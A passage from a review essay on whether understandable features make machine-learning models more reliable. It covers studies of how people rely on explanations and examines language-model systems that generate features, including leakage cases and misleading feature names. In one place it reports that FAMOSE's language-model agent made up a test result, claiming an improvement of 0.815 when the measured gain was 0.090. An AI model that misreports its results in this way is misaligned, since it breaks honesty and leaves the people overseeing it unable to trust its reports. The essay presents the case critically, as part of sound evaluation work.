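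One expert feature was the number of tests on which a student had scored above the class average. One Featuretools feature was the largest value of a running count of submitted assignments, which is simply the total number submitted. One TSFRESH feature was the correlation coefficient measuring how steadily a student's mouse clicks rose or fell.

Participants saw only plain-English descriptions and values, not the features' code names, so clumsy labels are less of a problem here than in the medal study. Still, no description could make the mouse-click correlation mean much to a student. The features also differed in subject. Most students know that good marks help people pass, but few know how mouse clicks relate to passing.

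Participants first made their own prediction, then saw the model's and could revise theirs. They did this with no explanation of the model, then with a ranking of the features' importance, and finally with SHAP charts. Each time, they rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 5. Everyone earned $5, and the most accurate tenth received another $2.

### What they accepted

The table gives the average results per participant.

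| | Expert | Featuretools | TSFRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted or wrong ones rejected | 8.71 | 7.89 | 6.77 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 2.41 | 2.34 | 1.81 |
| Correct predictions rejected | 0.88 | 1.76 | 3.42 |
| Initial trust (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.11 | 2.70 |
| Decision time (seconds) | 31.8 | 23.3 | 25.1 |
| Switched from disagreeing to agreeing with the model | 14.1% | 22.4% | 17.6% |

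The paper's chart of trust scores probably swaps the labels of the two automated methods. It gives 3.11 for TSFRESH and 2.70 for Featuretools, but the paper's regression puts Featuretools 0.315 below the expert features and TSFRESH 0.729 below. Subtracting these differences from the expert features' score of 3.42 gives 3.11 for Featuretools and 2.69 for TSFRESH. The table uses the corrected order, which also fits the students' reluctance to accept predictions based on TSFRESH.

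The paper's counts of predictions don't add up either. It reports 36 rounds, but its 9 wrong and 28 correct predictions make 37. The first three rows of the table add up to 12 for each kind of feature. The counts would agree if each student judged 12 predictions for each kind of feature and the models were right in 27 of the 36 cases. Four sets of features at three levels of explanation would also make 12.

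If so, each kind of feature came with about nine correct predictions and three wrong ones, and we can work out how often students accepted each.

| | Expert | Featuretools | TSFRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted when the model was right | 90% | 80% | 62% |
| Accepted when the model was wrong | 80% | 78% | 60% |

Students with expert features accepted more predictions, both correct and incorrect. Most of the improvement over TSFRESH came from agreeing more often with a model that was usually right. A student who accepted every prediction would have been right 9 times out of 12, slightly more than the 8.71 students averaged with expert features. Tang and Bosch suggest that familiar features helped students judge when to trust the model, and the ten-point gap in the first column may reflect a little of that.

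Tang and Bosch expected more over-reliance on the automated features, because people might defer to something that looked sophisticated, but found less. One possible reason is that the student participants and the models made the same mistakes. In one example from the paper, a student has an average score of 98. Almost anyone would predict a pass, and the model might too. If that student failed, a participant who had never trusted the model would still count as having accepted its wrong prediction.

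Students took about seven to nine seconds longer to decide when the features were familiar, although the researchers had also expected familiar features to make decisions faster. Students may have thought harder about information they could use and given up sooner on mouse-click correlations. Despite the extra time, they accepted most of the wrong predictions.

Students' trust in the automated features stayed lower than their trust in the expert features, even as they saw how the models performed and received more detailed explanations. This fits the argument that SHAP cannot make up for an obscure feature. Practitioners' clients may not get used to such features either, although they would have much longer to do so than these students did.

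The models were about equally accurate, so the students' greater trust in expert features did not reflect better performance. This is only partial evidence against the practitioners' belief that understandable features are more reliable, because Tang and Bosch measured accuracy on held-out records from the same data. They did not test which features would still work on next year's students.

### What a wrongful acceptance would have to cost

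Expert features led students to reject 2.54 fewer correct predictions on average than TSFRESH features did (0.88 vs. 3.42), but to accept 0.60 more wrong ones (2.41 vs. 1.81). Expert features are therefore worse only if accepting a wrong prediction is more than about 4.2 times (2.54 / 0.60) as harmful as rejecting a correct one. Tang and Bosch do not report this ratio, which is calculated from their averages.

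The regression coefficients would give a much lower figure of about 1.2, because they put the difference in wrongful rejections at 0.73. The averages are more credible. Each student made the same number of decisions with each kind of feature, so an increase in one outcome must be offset by decreases in the others, which is true of the averages but not of the coefficients.

The figure of 4.2 also depends on how often the model is right. The next table assumes that people accept right and wrong predictions at the same rates as the students did.

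| Model's accuracy | Wrongful rejections avoided per 100 predictions | Wrongful acceptances added per 100 predictions | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16.9 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 75% | 21.2 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 95% | 26.8 | 1 | 27 |

Understandable features are therefore safer when the model is good. People's tendency to accept predictions too readily matters much more when the model is poor.

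Accepting a wrong prediction and rejecting a correct one can differ in cost if they lead to different wrong decisions. Suppose a lender loses $5,000 by approving someone who defaults and $500 by refusing someone who would have repaid. If the model's mistakes are all approvals of future defaulters, and the correct predictions that staff reject are all approvals of good borrowers, accepting a wrong prediction costs 10 times as much as rejecting a correct one. The expert features would then lose money. Over 12 decisions, they would save 2.54 × $500 = $1,270 because staff reject fewer correct predictions, but cost 0.60 × $5,000 = $3,000 because staff accept more wrong ones.

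Now suppose the model's only mistakes are refusing good borrowers, and the only correct decisions staff overrule are refusals of people who would default. The same features would save $12,700 and cost $300. A practitioner who wants to know whether clear features will help a client should therefore find out which kind of mistake the model tends to make.

### Trust is easy to raise

Across other studies, explanations are only weakly related to trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, a meta-analysis of 90 studies, Atf and Lewis (2025) found a correlation of about 0.2. They call this moderate in the abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use in the paper. Explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared).

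The results also varied more than chance would explain. Judging by the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation could be close to zero in some settings and almost 0.4 in others. An explanation may therefore matter a great deal to P1's product managers and hardly at all to someone else. The correlation doesn't measure whether the people who trusted a system were right to do so.

The mere presence of an explanation may raise trust. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite evidence that people treat explanations as "a general signal of competence" and do not evaluate each one. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite a study in which placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, produced about as much trust as real ones. They also describe an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory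 failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias. Afroogh and colleagues argue against this kind of explanation, so they are likely to pick unfavourable examples.

However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reached the conclusion in its title, so the effect of explanations is not always harmful.

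Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people think about the explanations. Their 199 participants looked at photos of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These obstacles reduced over-reliance on the AI but did not eliminate it, and participants trusted the most effective designs least.

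If that result holds more widely, a practitioner who asks clients which version of a model they trust most could end up choosing the one that protects those clients least. A little distrust can be useful because it makes people check. A participant in *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

### Bathrooms and bedrooms

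People can know exactly how a model works and still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total used a model to help them estimate New York apartment prices. The model used either two or eight familiar features, such as floor area and distance from the subway, but both versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions.

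People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment, they were also slightly more confident in the model than people who saw the eight-feature version without its formula. But they followed the model no more closely. Most participants would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. People who saw the formula could have spotted this from it, but in the first two experiments they corrected the estimate less than people who did not see it.

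In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, it returned for both unusual apartments, except when a message pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the numbers in the formula probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

The researchers, however, had used the formula to work out where the model would fail, and designed the three-bathroom apartment to match. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model. Both the researchers and the participants understood the formula, but only the researchers were looking for a weakness. A practitioner who keeps a feature because it is clear will get little protection from its clarity without also looking for weaknesses.

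### Data scientists miss a planted fault

Practitioners have more training than the public, but they make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used charts from a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature. The other five used SHAP charts of a more complicated model.

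Kaur and colleagues had planted several faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. Suppose 20 people in a dataset are really 38, and 5 of them are high earners. If the change adds 25 high earners, the share of high earners at that age rises from 25% to 67% (30 out of 45). The model then learns to associate being 38 with unusually high pay.

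Age is among the easiest features to understand, yet only four of the 11 data scientists questioned a sharp spike at 38 in the charts. One wrote that they were "not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Only one of the 11 noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

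Some of that confidence came from the tools' reputation. One participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Similarly, some practitioners in the medal study trusted a feature because of the icon next to it.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This group was less confident than the people who saw the real charts that the model was reasonable, which suggests that they paid some attention to what the features meant. But they were about as willing to deploy the model.

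Participants with more machine learning experience tended to be warier of deploying the model, but there were exceptions. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in rearranged charts.

### When understanding is evidence

A practitioner could reply that these participants were careless, and that understanding a feature still makes a careful person more likely to notice if it is unreliable. The leak in the brain-injury model is an example. This reply is the best argument for the practitioners' second reason.

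But some faults don't show in a feature's description. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) predicted whether students on ASSISTments, a tutoring platform, would answer their next question correctly. One of their features was a student's accuracy on the last ten questions. A teacher could explain what it measures, how to compute it and why it should matter.

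In the 2009 data, however, a question that tested several skills appeared once for each skill, with the same result each time. For the second copy, the "last ten questions" therefore included the answer the model was supposed to predict. Of the 459,208 rows, 176,103 were repeats. The feature alone had an AUC of 0.965 on the repeats, compared with 0.674 on first copies.

Padi and colleagues exposed the leak by checking how well each feature predicted the outcome by itself. A practitioner can run this check without understanding the feature, but understanding it helps with interpreting the result. A score of 0.965 looks suspicious because ten earlier answers can't plausibly predict the next one almost perfectly. If nobody understood the feature, people might mistake the same score for a very good result.

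Padi and colleagues found another leak in a feature that measured a skill's difficulty as the share of correct answers to questions on it. They first calculated this share without the answer the model was predicting, which leaked that answer. Suppose seven out of ten answers are correct. Leaving out a correct answer makes the share six out of nine, or 67%, while leaving out a wrong one makes it seven out of nine, or 78%. The model can therefore learn that 67% means the answer is correct and 78% means it is wrong.

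This trick works only on the training data, and the AUC on test data fell from about 0.77 to about 0.63. The researchers discovered the mistake when they removed the features that seemed most important, retrained the model, and did not see the expected drop in performance. Many practitioners would have approved the feature after reading its description.

How much understanding helps thus depends on where the fault lies and what else the reader knows.

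| Fault | Would the feature or formula reveal it? | What the reader would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Notes mention a brain bleed | Yes | Knowledge of when doctors write the notes |
| Every bathroom adds $350,000 | Yes | A reason to think about unusual apartments |
| The shop's sum of averages rises when visits become shorter | Yes | Advance notice of changes to the website |
| Difficulty leaks the answer | Only after working through the arithmetic | A small example or a retraining test |
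| Questions appear more than once | No | Knowledge of the data file, or a check of each feature |
| Missing ages become 38 | No, but a chart would | Willingness to question the spike |

Understanding a feature is useful evidence that it is reliable if a fault would show in the feature's meaning and the reader knows how the data were produced, looks for problems before approving the feature, and is willing to drop it. An obscure feature can't be reviewed this way. If nobody has reviewed an understandable feature, the fact that someone could have is much weaker evidence than a review it has passed.

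Another argument for understandable features is that a good reason for a feature makes it more credible, provided the person had the reason before seeing the result. Suppose software tries 800 features unrelated to the outcome. At the usual 5% significance level, about 40 will seem to predict it by chance. If a person proposes ten equally useless features, an average of only 0.5 will seem to do so.

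Reasons that people invent after seeing the results are worth much less. One participant who saw Kaur and colleagues' rearranged charts still told a story about education, marriage and race that made "actual sense". Another, who saw the real charts, explained that widowed people earn more because they inherit assets. Practitioners who search hundreds of machine-generated features for ones they can explain may also invent reasons. They can guard against this by writing down which features they expect to work before they see the scores, or by testing their choices on data that the software has not used.

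### From students to practitioners

Tang and Bosch's participants were closer to clients or decision makers than to practitioners, because they decided whether to believe a prediction but could not examine the data or retrain the model. They knew a lot about being a student, much as a credit officer knows about lending, so clients would plausibly also accept more predictions, right and wrong, when they recognise the features. The figure of 4.2 is unlikely to hold for clients, since it depends on the model, the features and a task in which students could gain at most $2 by being accurate.

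A practitioner who deletes a useful feature affects every later prediction, while a student who rejects a correct prediction gets only one answer wrong. But practitioners can also measure what the model loses without the feature, so they have less excuse for relying on an impression.

Kaur and colleagues' study is better evidence about practitioners' judgement. It suggests that practitioners too can mistake a familiar feature for a sound one, and that experience helps somewhat. But its participants examined models somebody else had built, and all the features were understandable, so the study doesn't show whether they would have found more or fewer faults in obscure features.

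Few studies could fill this gap. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. Twenty used novices, and two used people with expertise in the field or in AI. Sarpong and Commey also note that researchers rarely test explanations of this kind with experts doing real work.

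A suitable experiment would give practitioners a mix of clear and obscure features, some of which leak the outcome or depend on a coincidence. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar method for testing explanations of text models, in which researchers plant a misleading shortcut and confirm that the model uses it before they test the explanations. The practitioners would choose which features to keep, and the researchers would test the resulting models on later data without the leaks. If people removed more of the faulty features when the descriptions were clear, understanding the features would have made their models more reliable. Their models would only have become easier to explain if they mostly removed obscure features, whether faulty or not.

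## Language models that write both the feature and its explanation

In the medal study, practitioners disliked the templated descriptions of AI features and asked for human-like ones, which language models can write. But language models can also give a plausible reason for almost any feature, good or bad, so practitioners can no longer count on a poor feature having a poor explanation.

### How the loop works

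Most of these systems repeat the same few steps:

1. The practitioner tells the language model what to predict and describes each column, for example "average yearly balance, in euros".
2. The language model writes code for a new column, with a name and a reason why it should help.
3. Software runs the code and trains a predictive model with and without the new column.
4. If the score rises on validation data (records set aside for comparing options), the software keeps the column. Otherwise it discards it.
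5. The language model receives the result and proposes another feature.

The loop tests the feature's code but does not check the language model's explanation of why the feature should help. If the feature raises the score for a different reason, the practitioner ends up with a wrong explanation alongside the feature.

Hollmann, Müller and Hutter introduced this approach in 2023 with CAAFE, short for context-aware automated feature engineering. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAAFE raised the average AUC from 0.79 to 0.82 on 14 datasets. In LLM-FE, which Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy published in 2025, the language model alters features that have already scored well, and the method keeps the best of the altered versions.

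In *FAMOSE*, Burghardt, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the language model an agent that can inspect the data, run code and revise a feature before submitting it. They give it up to ten steps in each of up to 20 rounds and instruct it to keep going until a feature improves the score by 1%. An ordinary algorithm then chooses the final columns, favouring those closely related to the outcome but not to one another.

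*SymboLLM-FE* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) starts with formulas instead. It sorts the columns by how consistently each one rises or falls with the outcome, takes runs of neighbouring columns, and searches for a formula that predicts the outcome from each run. With 20 columns, it tries 66 runs rather than more than a million possible combinations. The language model then receives the formulas and their errors and uses them to write new features. For each feature, it must add a comment giving a name, a reason and a use.

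The language model therefore has information about which formulas work before it writes the reasons. The data scientist who attributed widowed people's high earnings to inheritance was in the same position.

### Where the gains come from

Burghardt and colleagues ran CAAFE and FAMOSE on 19 classification tasks. Each raised the AUC by 0.32% on average, or about 0.003. That is a tenth of the gain originally reported for CAAFE on a different set of tasks.

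Most of this gain came from a single task, predicting which way a balance scale will tip. Without that task, CAAFE's average gain would be close to zero, and FAMOSE's would become a loss of about 0.2%. FAMOSE also reduced error by an average of 2.0% across seven tasks of predicting an amount, but nearly all of that reduction came from one forest-fire dataset.

FAMOSE accepts only features that raise the validation score, but on the final test data it did worse than the original columns on nine of the 19 tasks, better on six and the same on four. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and some of the losses may come from the last step, which can also remove original columns.

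Cheng and colleagues compared the other systems on six tasks. The first four rows below show the percentage of correct predictions, and the last two show errors, where lower is better.

| Task | Original columns | CAAFE | LLM-FE | SymboLLM-FE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 77.03 | 78.00 | 76.67 | 77.00 |
| Passengers on an imaginary spaceship | 80.79 | 80.99 | 80.22 | 81.27 |
| Choice of contraceptive | 57.85 | 57.78 | 57.29 | 57.97 |
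| Students' success or dropout | 77.33 | 77.29 | 76.42 | 77.89 |
| Aircraft control (error) | 5.10 | 5.03 | 5.05 | 5.02 |
| Tesla's share price (error) | 2.39 | 2.66 | 2.39 | 2.16 |

SymboLLM-FE did best on five of the six tasks. But on the first four, its average gain over the original columns was about 0.3 percentage points, almost the same as CAAFE's. Its credit risk result had a standard deviation of 1.63 points across runs, more than the difference between any two systems on that task.

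LLM-FE did worse than the original columns on all four classification tasks. This may not be a fair test of the idea, because Burghardt and colleagues found errors in LLM-FE's published code and left it out of their own comparison. For example, the code turned categories such as "dog", "cat" and "car" into 0, 1 and 2, which gives them an order they don't have.

These systems ran on language models much weaker than the best ones available in December 2026. In one comparison, SymboLLM-FE was right 76.8% of the time with GPT-4 and 79.5% with the later DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering. Newer models would probably write even better features. For now, though, a practitioner who drops a generated feature because nobody can explain it will often lose very little.

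### Good and bad reasons in a single run

The balance scale example shows what a language model can do with knowledge of the subject. The data give the weight on each side and its distance from the middle. The scale tips towards the side with the larger moment, which is weight times distance. With 3 units of weight at distance 4 on the left and 2 units at distance 5 on the right, the moments are 12 and 10, so the scale tips left.

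FAMOSE's language model recognised this as a physics problem and proposed seven features, each with a reason.

| Feature | Reason the language model gave | Does the reason hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Left moment minus right moment | Its sign shows which way the scale tips | Yes, always |
| Left moment divided by right moment | Above 1, the scale tips left | Yes, but the difference already shows this |
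| Logarithm of that ratio | Handles skewed distributions better | Not for a tree-based model |
| Total weight and total distance (two features) | Provide context about the scale of the problem | Not by themselves, since swapping the two sides changes the result but not the totals |
| Each moment squared (two features) | Captures non-linear relationships | Not for a tree-based model, which gets the same information from the moment itself |

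The first feature alone raised the AUC from 0.91 to 1, and the final step discarded the four original columns. The feature is also about as explainable as a feature can be, since anyone can calculate it and say why it works.

But the language model also made up a test result for this feature, reporting an improvement of 0.815 when the measured improvement was 0.090. A reader could have spotted this without running anything, because an AUC of 0.91 can't rise by more than 0.09. Burghardt and colleagues expected made-up results, so separate software tests every feature again after the agent finishes.

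### The logarithm of cholesterol

The reason for the logarithm in the table sounds technical enough to go unquestioned, and a medical reason can be even more persuasive. Suppose a language model proposes the logarithm of cholesterol as a feature for predicting heart disease, and explains that each extra unit of cholesterol does less additional harm at high levels. A doctor might find this plausible, even though the feature adds essentially nothing if the predictive model is a decision tree.

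A decision tree splits patients by asking whether a value is above or below a cut-off. Here are four invented patients:

| Patient | Cholesterol (mg/dL) | Natural logarithm | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 5.08 | No |
| B | 190 | 5.25 | No |
| C | 240 | 5.48 | Yes |
| D | 310 | 5.74 | Yes |

The logarithm changes the distances between patients but not their order, so the tree can separate the same groups with either column. A cut-off halfway between B and C is 215 on the original scale and 5.36 on the logarithmic one, which corresponds to about 213.5. Only new patients with values between 213.5 and 215 would get a different prediction.

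The logarithm would matter in a model that fits straight lines. With the original column, a rise from 150 to 200 counts as much as a rise from 240 to 290, because both are 50 units. With the logarithm, the rise from 150 to 200 counts as much as a rise from 240 to 320, because both are increases of a third. The logarithm could also matter in a tree if the code first combined it with another column. The same explanation can thus be relevant to one predictive model and irrelevant to another. Burghardt and colleagues did not specify in their prompt to the language model which kind would use its features.

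The validation score might still rise. A random forest considers a random selection of columns at each split, so a second cholesterol column makes cholesterol more likely to be included. That could change the score slightly in either direction, and the loop keeps the feature if the score happens to rise. A feature-importance chart could then make the logarithm look useful, because the trees would use it for some splits and the original column for others.

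### Is it the feature or the text that people can interpret?

Researchers disagree about whether features like these are interpretable. Burghardt and colleagues write that the language model's reasons make FAMOSE's features easier to interpret. Cheng and colleagues write that systems of this kind, including CAAFE, have "semantic interpretability" because the systems draw on background knowledge. But Mahesh and colleagues rate CAAFE's interpretability as "Low" and say such features are "often difficult for domain experts to interpret or validate".

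CAAFE's supporters and Mahesh and colleagues can both be right. The supporters are impressed that CAAFE produces text people can read, while Mahesh and colleagues are judging the calculation, which can be an arbitrary mixture of columns regardless of the accompanying text.

Li and colleagues give the example of WIFI_CLEANLINESS_BOOKING, a feature their system selected for predicting whether airline passengers are satisfied. It multiplies a passenger's ratings of the wifi, the cleanliness and the ease of booking online. A language model could easily describe this as the overall quality of the journey. If the ratings run from 1 to 5, a passenger who gives 5, 5 and 1 gets 25, while one who gives 3 for everything gets 27. The calculation is simple, but airlines have no name for what it measures, even when it comes with a good description.

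Mahesh and colleagues prefer yes-or-no rules. Their language model writes rules that help predict which start-up founders will succeed, such as whether a founder attended one of the world's top 50 universities and has already sold a company or taken one public. An investor can check this against a CV. The software keeps a rule only if it applies to between 1% and 50% of founders and those founders succeed significantly more often than average.

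None of the three papers settles the question by asking users. Mahesh and colleagues assigned the "Low" rating themselves, and they also gave themselves a "High".

### Plausible features that are weak or wrong

A feature can make sense in its field and still predict poorly. Cheng and colleagues found that language models often propose such features without guidance from the data, which is why the team started with formulas.

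Language models can also get the facts wrong. *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering* (Lim and Yoon, 2025) gives the example of a generated rule that points to diabetes if glucose is at most 100 and insulin is at most 10. Diabetes is associated with high glucose, so the rule has the direction backwards.

Lim and Yoon tested whether language models could identify the columns that matter most, say whether each makes the outcome more or less likely, and suggest a good cut-off. Suppose glucose ranges from 50 to 200 and the best cut-off is 125. A language model that suggests 100 is off by 25 out of a range of 150, so its cut-off score is 1 − 25/150 = 0.83. Its direction score is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

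Reliability varied considerably among the eight datasets. Better examples improved it, but more examples or longer descriptions did not necessarily help. The six language models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and five small open ones, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes. The correct answers also came from the datasets, so a language model could lose points for an answer that reflects medical knowledge missing from a small sample.

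Another of Li and colleagues' examples has a misleading name. MULTI_AXIS_RISK_COMPOSITE, a feature for predicting diabetes, sounds like a number that rises with risk. The code first multiplies a person's age by how many of three conditions they have: high blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease. But it then lowers the result by dividing by a quantity that grows with smoking and body mass index, and raises it by multiplying by one that grows with healthy habits.

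Take two people with a body mass index of 29 and a starting value of 10. Neither drinks heavily or has skipped seeing a doctor because of the cost.

| | Non-smoker who exercises and eats fruit and vegetables | Smoker who does none of these |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 10 | 10 |
| Divided by 1 + smoker × (1 + body mass index) | 1 | 31 |
| Multiplied by 1 + number of healthy habits | 4 | 1 |
| "Risk composite" | 40 | 0.32 |

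The person with the healthier habits gets a value 124 times as high. Body mass index makes no difference for non-smokers, because the code multiplies it by zero. The feature could still be useful in a predictive model, since the model uses only its values and not its name. But a manager who reads "risk composite" in a presentation would think the healthier person is at higher risk.

### What 31 practitioners gained

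Li and colleagues tested their system with 31 engineers, researchers and graduate students in machine learning. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of three ways of working with a language model and gave each person 40 rounds to improve a model that predicted passengers' satisfaction.

In the first group, participants told the language model what to do in every round, and it wrote the code. In the second, the language model proposed the features and decided when to ask the participant which of two was more promising. The third group used Li and colleagues' method, in which a separate algorithm asks only when the answer could be worth the effort. The table compares the third group with the other two.

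| | Compared with participants who led | Compared with the language model deciding when to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the final model | Better (p = 0.011) | No significant difference reported |
| Time taken | Less (p < 0.001) | Less (p = 0.02) |
| Mental workload | Lower (p < 0.001) | Lower (p = 0.043) |
| Satisfaction | No significant difference reported | Somewhat higher (p = 0.072) |

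The p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two ways of working were equally good. The difference in satisfaction is not significant by the usual 5% standard. The study had only about ten people in each group, so it could have missed real differences.

Before participants started, Li and colleagues showed them SHAP charts of how important each original column was, intending to give them some expertise in the task. If the charts showed that wifi mattered a lot, for example, participants could guess that a new feature based on wifi would score well. But charts of the original columns do not show what a new feature measures or whether the reason for it is true.

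The study did not measure whether participants understood their features or could have justified them. The researchers asked whether participants would trust the system in future but do not discuss the answers. The time savings might even have reduced understanding, because someone who has only answered a few questions may not know why each feature exists, whereas someone who has told the language model what to create in every round at least knows that. The researchers could have checked by asking participants to calculate one of their features for an invented passenger, or to defend it to a colleague playing the manager.

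In Li and colleagues' larger tests on 18 datasets, GPT-4o took the place of the human who compared features. It received the SHAP scores along with each feature's name, code and rationale. On the 13 classification tasks, using a tree-based predictive model, its advice increased the average reduction in error from 9.0% to 11.2%.

### What makes people accept a language model's answer

The students in Tang and Bosch's study accepted more predictions, right and wrong, when they recognised the features. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with explanations written by a language model. They asked 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which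 was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why participants agreed more with the wrong answers in the first row. Explanations increased agreement whether the answer was right or wrong. Sources, by contrast, made participants more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

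Kim and colleagues got explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each one was correct, and it gave a reason every time. Three of these 12 explanations contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put just under half of them there. Participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but they still agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations.

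These were members of the public answering trivia questions, not practitioners judging features. Still, the results suggest that it would help to attach sources to a feature's explanation, as I13 at IBM wanted AutoAI to do. For the diabetes rule, a link to a medical guideline on glucose would let a practitioner see that the rule is backwards. The link would help only those who opened it, though, and 189 of the 308 participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked on a source.

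The "risk composite" also contains a contradiction between its name and its code, so a reader who sees only the name and a fluent paragraph won't notice it.

### Checking the explanation

A language model's explanation of a feature is easier to check than most things it writes, because the code is available. A practitioner can read the code and write their own one-line description before comparing it with the model's. They can also change one input at a time. For example, switching "smoker" from no to yes shows within seconds that the "risk composite" falls. Software can do some of the checking. FAMOSE makes the agent correct code that refers to nonexistent columns, but it would not catch a false claim about a column that exists.

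Calculating the feature by hand for a few records, especially unusual ones, can reveal problems that are easy to miss in the code. When SymboLLM-FE searches for formulas, it treats any number divided by zero as 1 so that the calculation never fails. If a formula divides debt by income, an applicant who owes $50,000 gets 1 whether they earn $50,000 or nothing. "Debt relative to income" would describe the formula well for most applicants but not for some of the riskiest. The language model's code might also handle zeros differently from the formula it is based on, so the practitioner should calculate the value from the final code.

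To see whether the feature contributes anything, the practitioner can retrain the model without it and compare the scores on records not used in the loop. Separate records are needed because FAMOSE can try up to 200 features on the same validation records, so some will do well by luck. The language model may also have seen the dataset before, since many popular datasets are online, along with advice on which features work. Li and colleagues therefore included a company's private data on 15,000 online shoppers. With a neural network making the predictions, their system reached an AUC of 0.926 without any human advice, compared with 0.909 for CAAFE, so its advantage there did not come from remembering the dataset.

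Running the whole loop again shows how stable the result is. Language models generate text partly at random, so a second run may produce different features with explanations that sound equally confident. If the new features score just as well, the first explanations were probably not the only good account of the data, and perhaps not a good one at all. This instability affects only the writing of the feature. As Mahesh and colleagues point out, saved code gives the same result for the same record every time, whereas a language model that judges each record separately may give different answers for the same record.

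Leakage can occur in the loop itself. Mahesh and colleagues' software tests each rule on all 4,500 founders before dividing them into groups to measure how well the final model predicts. Data from the founders in each held-out group have therefore already influenced the choice of rules, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they are. In the prompt for SymboLLM-FE, Cheng and colleagues describe the formulas' errors as coming from "the test set", although they write elsewhere that they reserve those records for the final evaluation. This may only be careless wording, but a practitioner who reuses the prompt should check which records the errors come from.

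Leakage in the columns is harder to catch automatically. FAMOSE removes the outcome before it runs a feature's code, so the code can't copy the outcome. But one of its tasks is to predict whether a bank's customers will agree to open a savings deposit after a phone call, and the columns include the length of the last call in seconds. A language model could write the explanation that interested customers stay on the line longer. The explanation would be true and would match the code, and the feature might improve the score in every run. A bank still couldn't use the feature to decide whom to call, because the length of a call isn't known until the call ends.

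## Choosing understandable features and explaining the rest

Practitioners who want features that other people understand can either choose such features before training the model or keep an obscure feature and explain it well enough for people to check it.

### Asking people whether they understand a feature

*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire that practitioners can use to find out which features people understand. People rate statements about a feature from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the feature's score is the average across everyone who rated it. There are eight statements for numerical features, such as debt, and nine for categorical features, such as a job applicant's degree. The statements form two groups.

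| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Understanding and measurement | "I know what this feature measures"; "I can understand the scale (units) of the feature" |
| Relation to the outcome | "I think that the feature is important for the outcome"; "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome" |

The researchers revised their first draft with the help of six experts, five laypeople and a pilot study. They then asked 1,440 adults to each rate three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring. They used half of the participants' answers to find which statements people tended to answer alike and to shorten the list of 28 statements. The other half confirmed that the statements formed two groups. For numerical features, the two groups correlated at only about 0.5, so people often know what a number measures without thinking that it belongs in the model.

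During the revisions, a layperson suggested asking whether a feature was fair, giving the example of postcodes in mortgage decisions. Rossberg and colleagues write that they left this out because it has nothing to do with understanding, yet one of the final statements is about fairness. Someone who knows what a postcode is but objects to its use will therefore lower its score. A practitioner who has to justify a model may want to know about such objections, but should look at them separately from problems of understanding to avoid mistaking disapproval for confusion.

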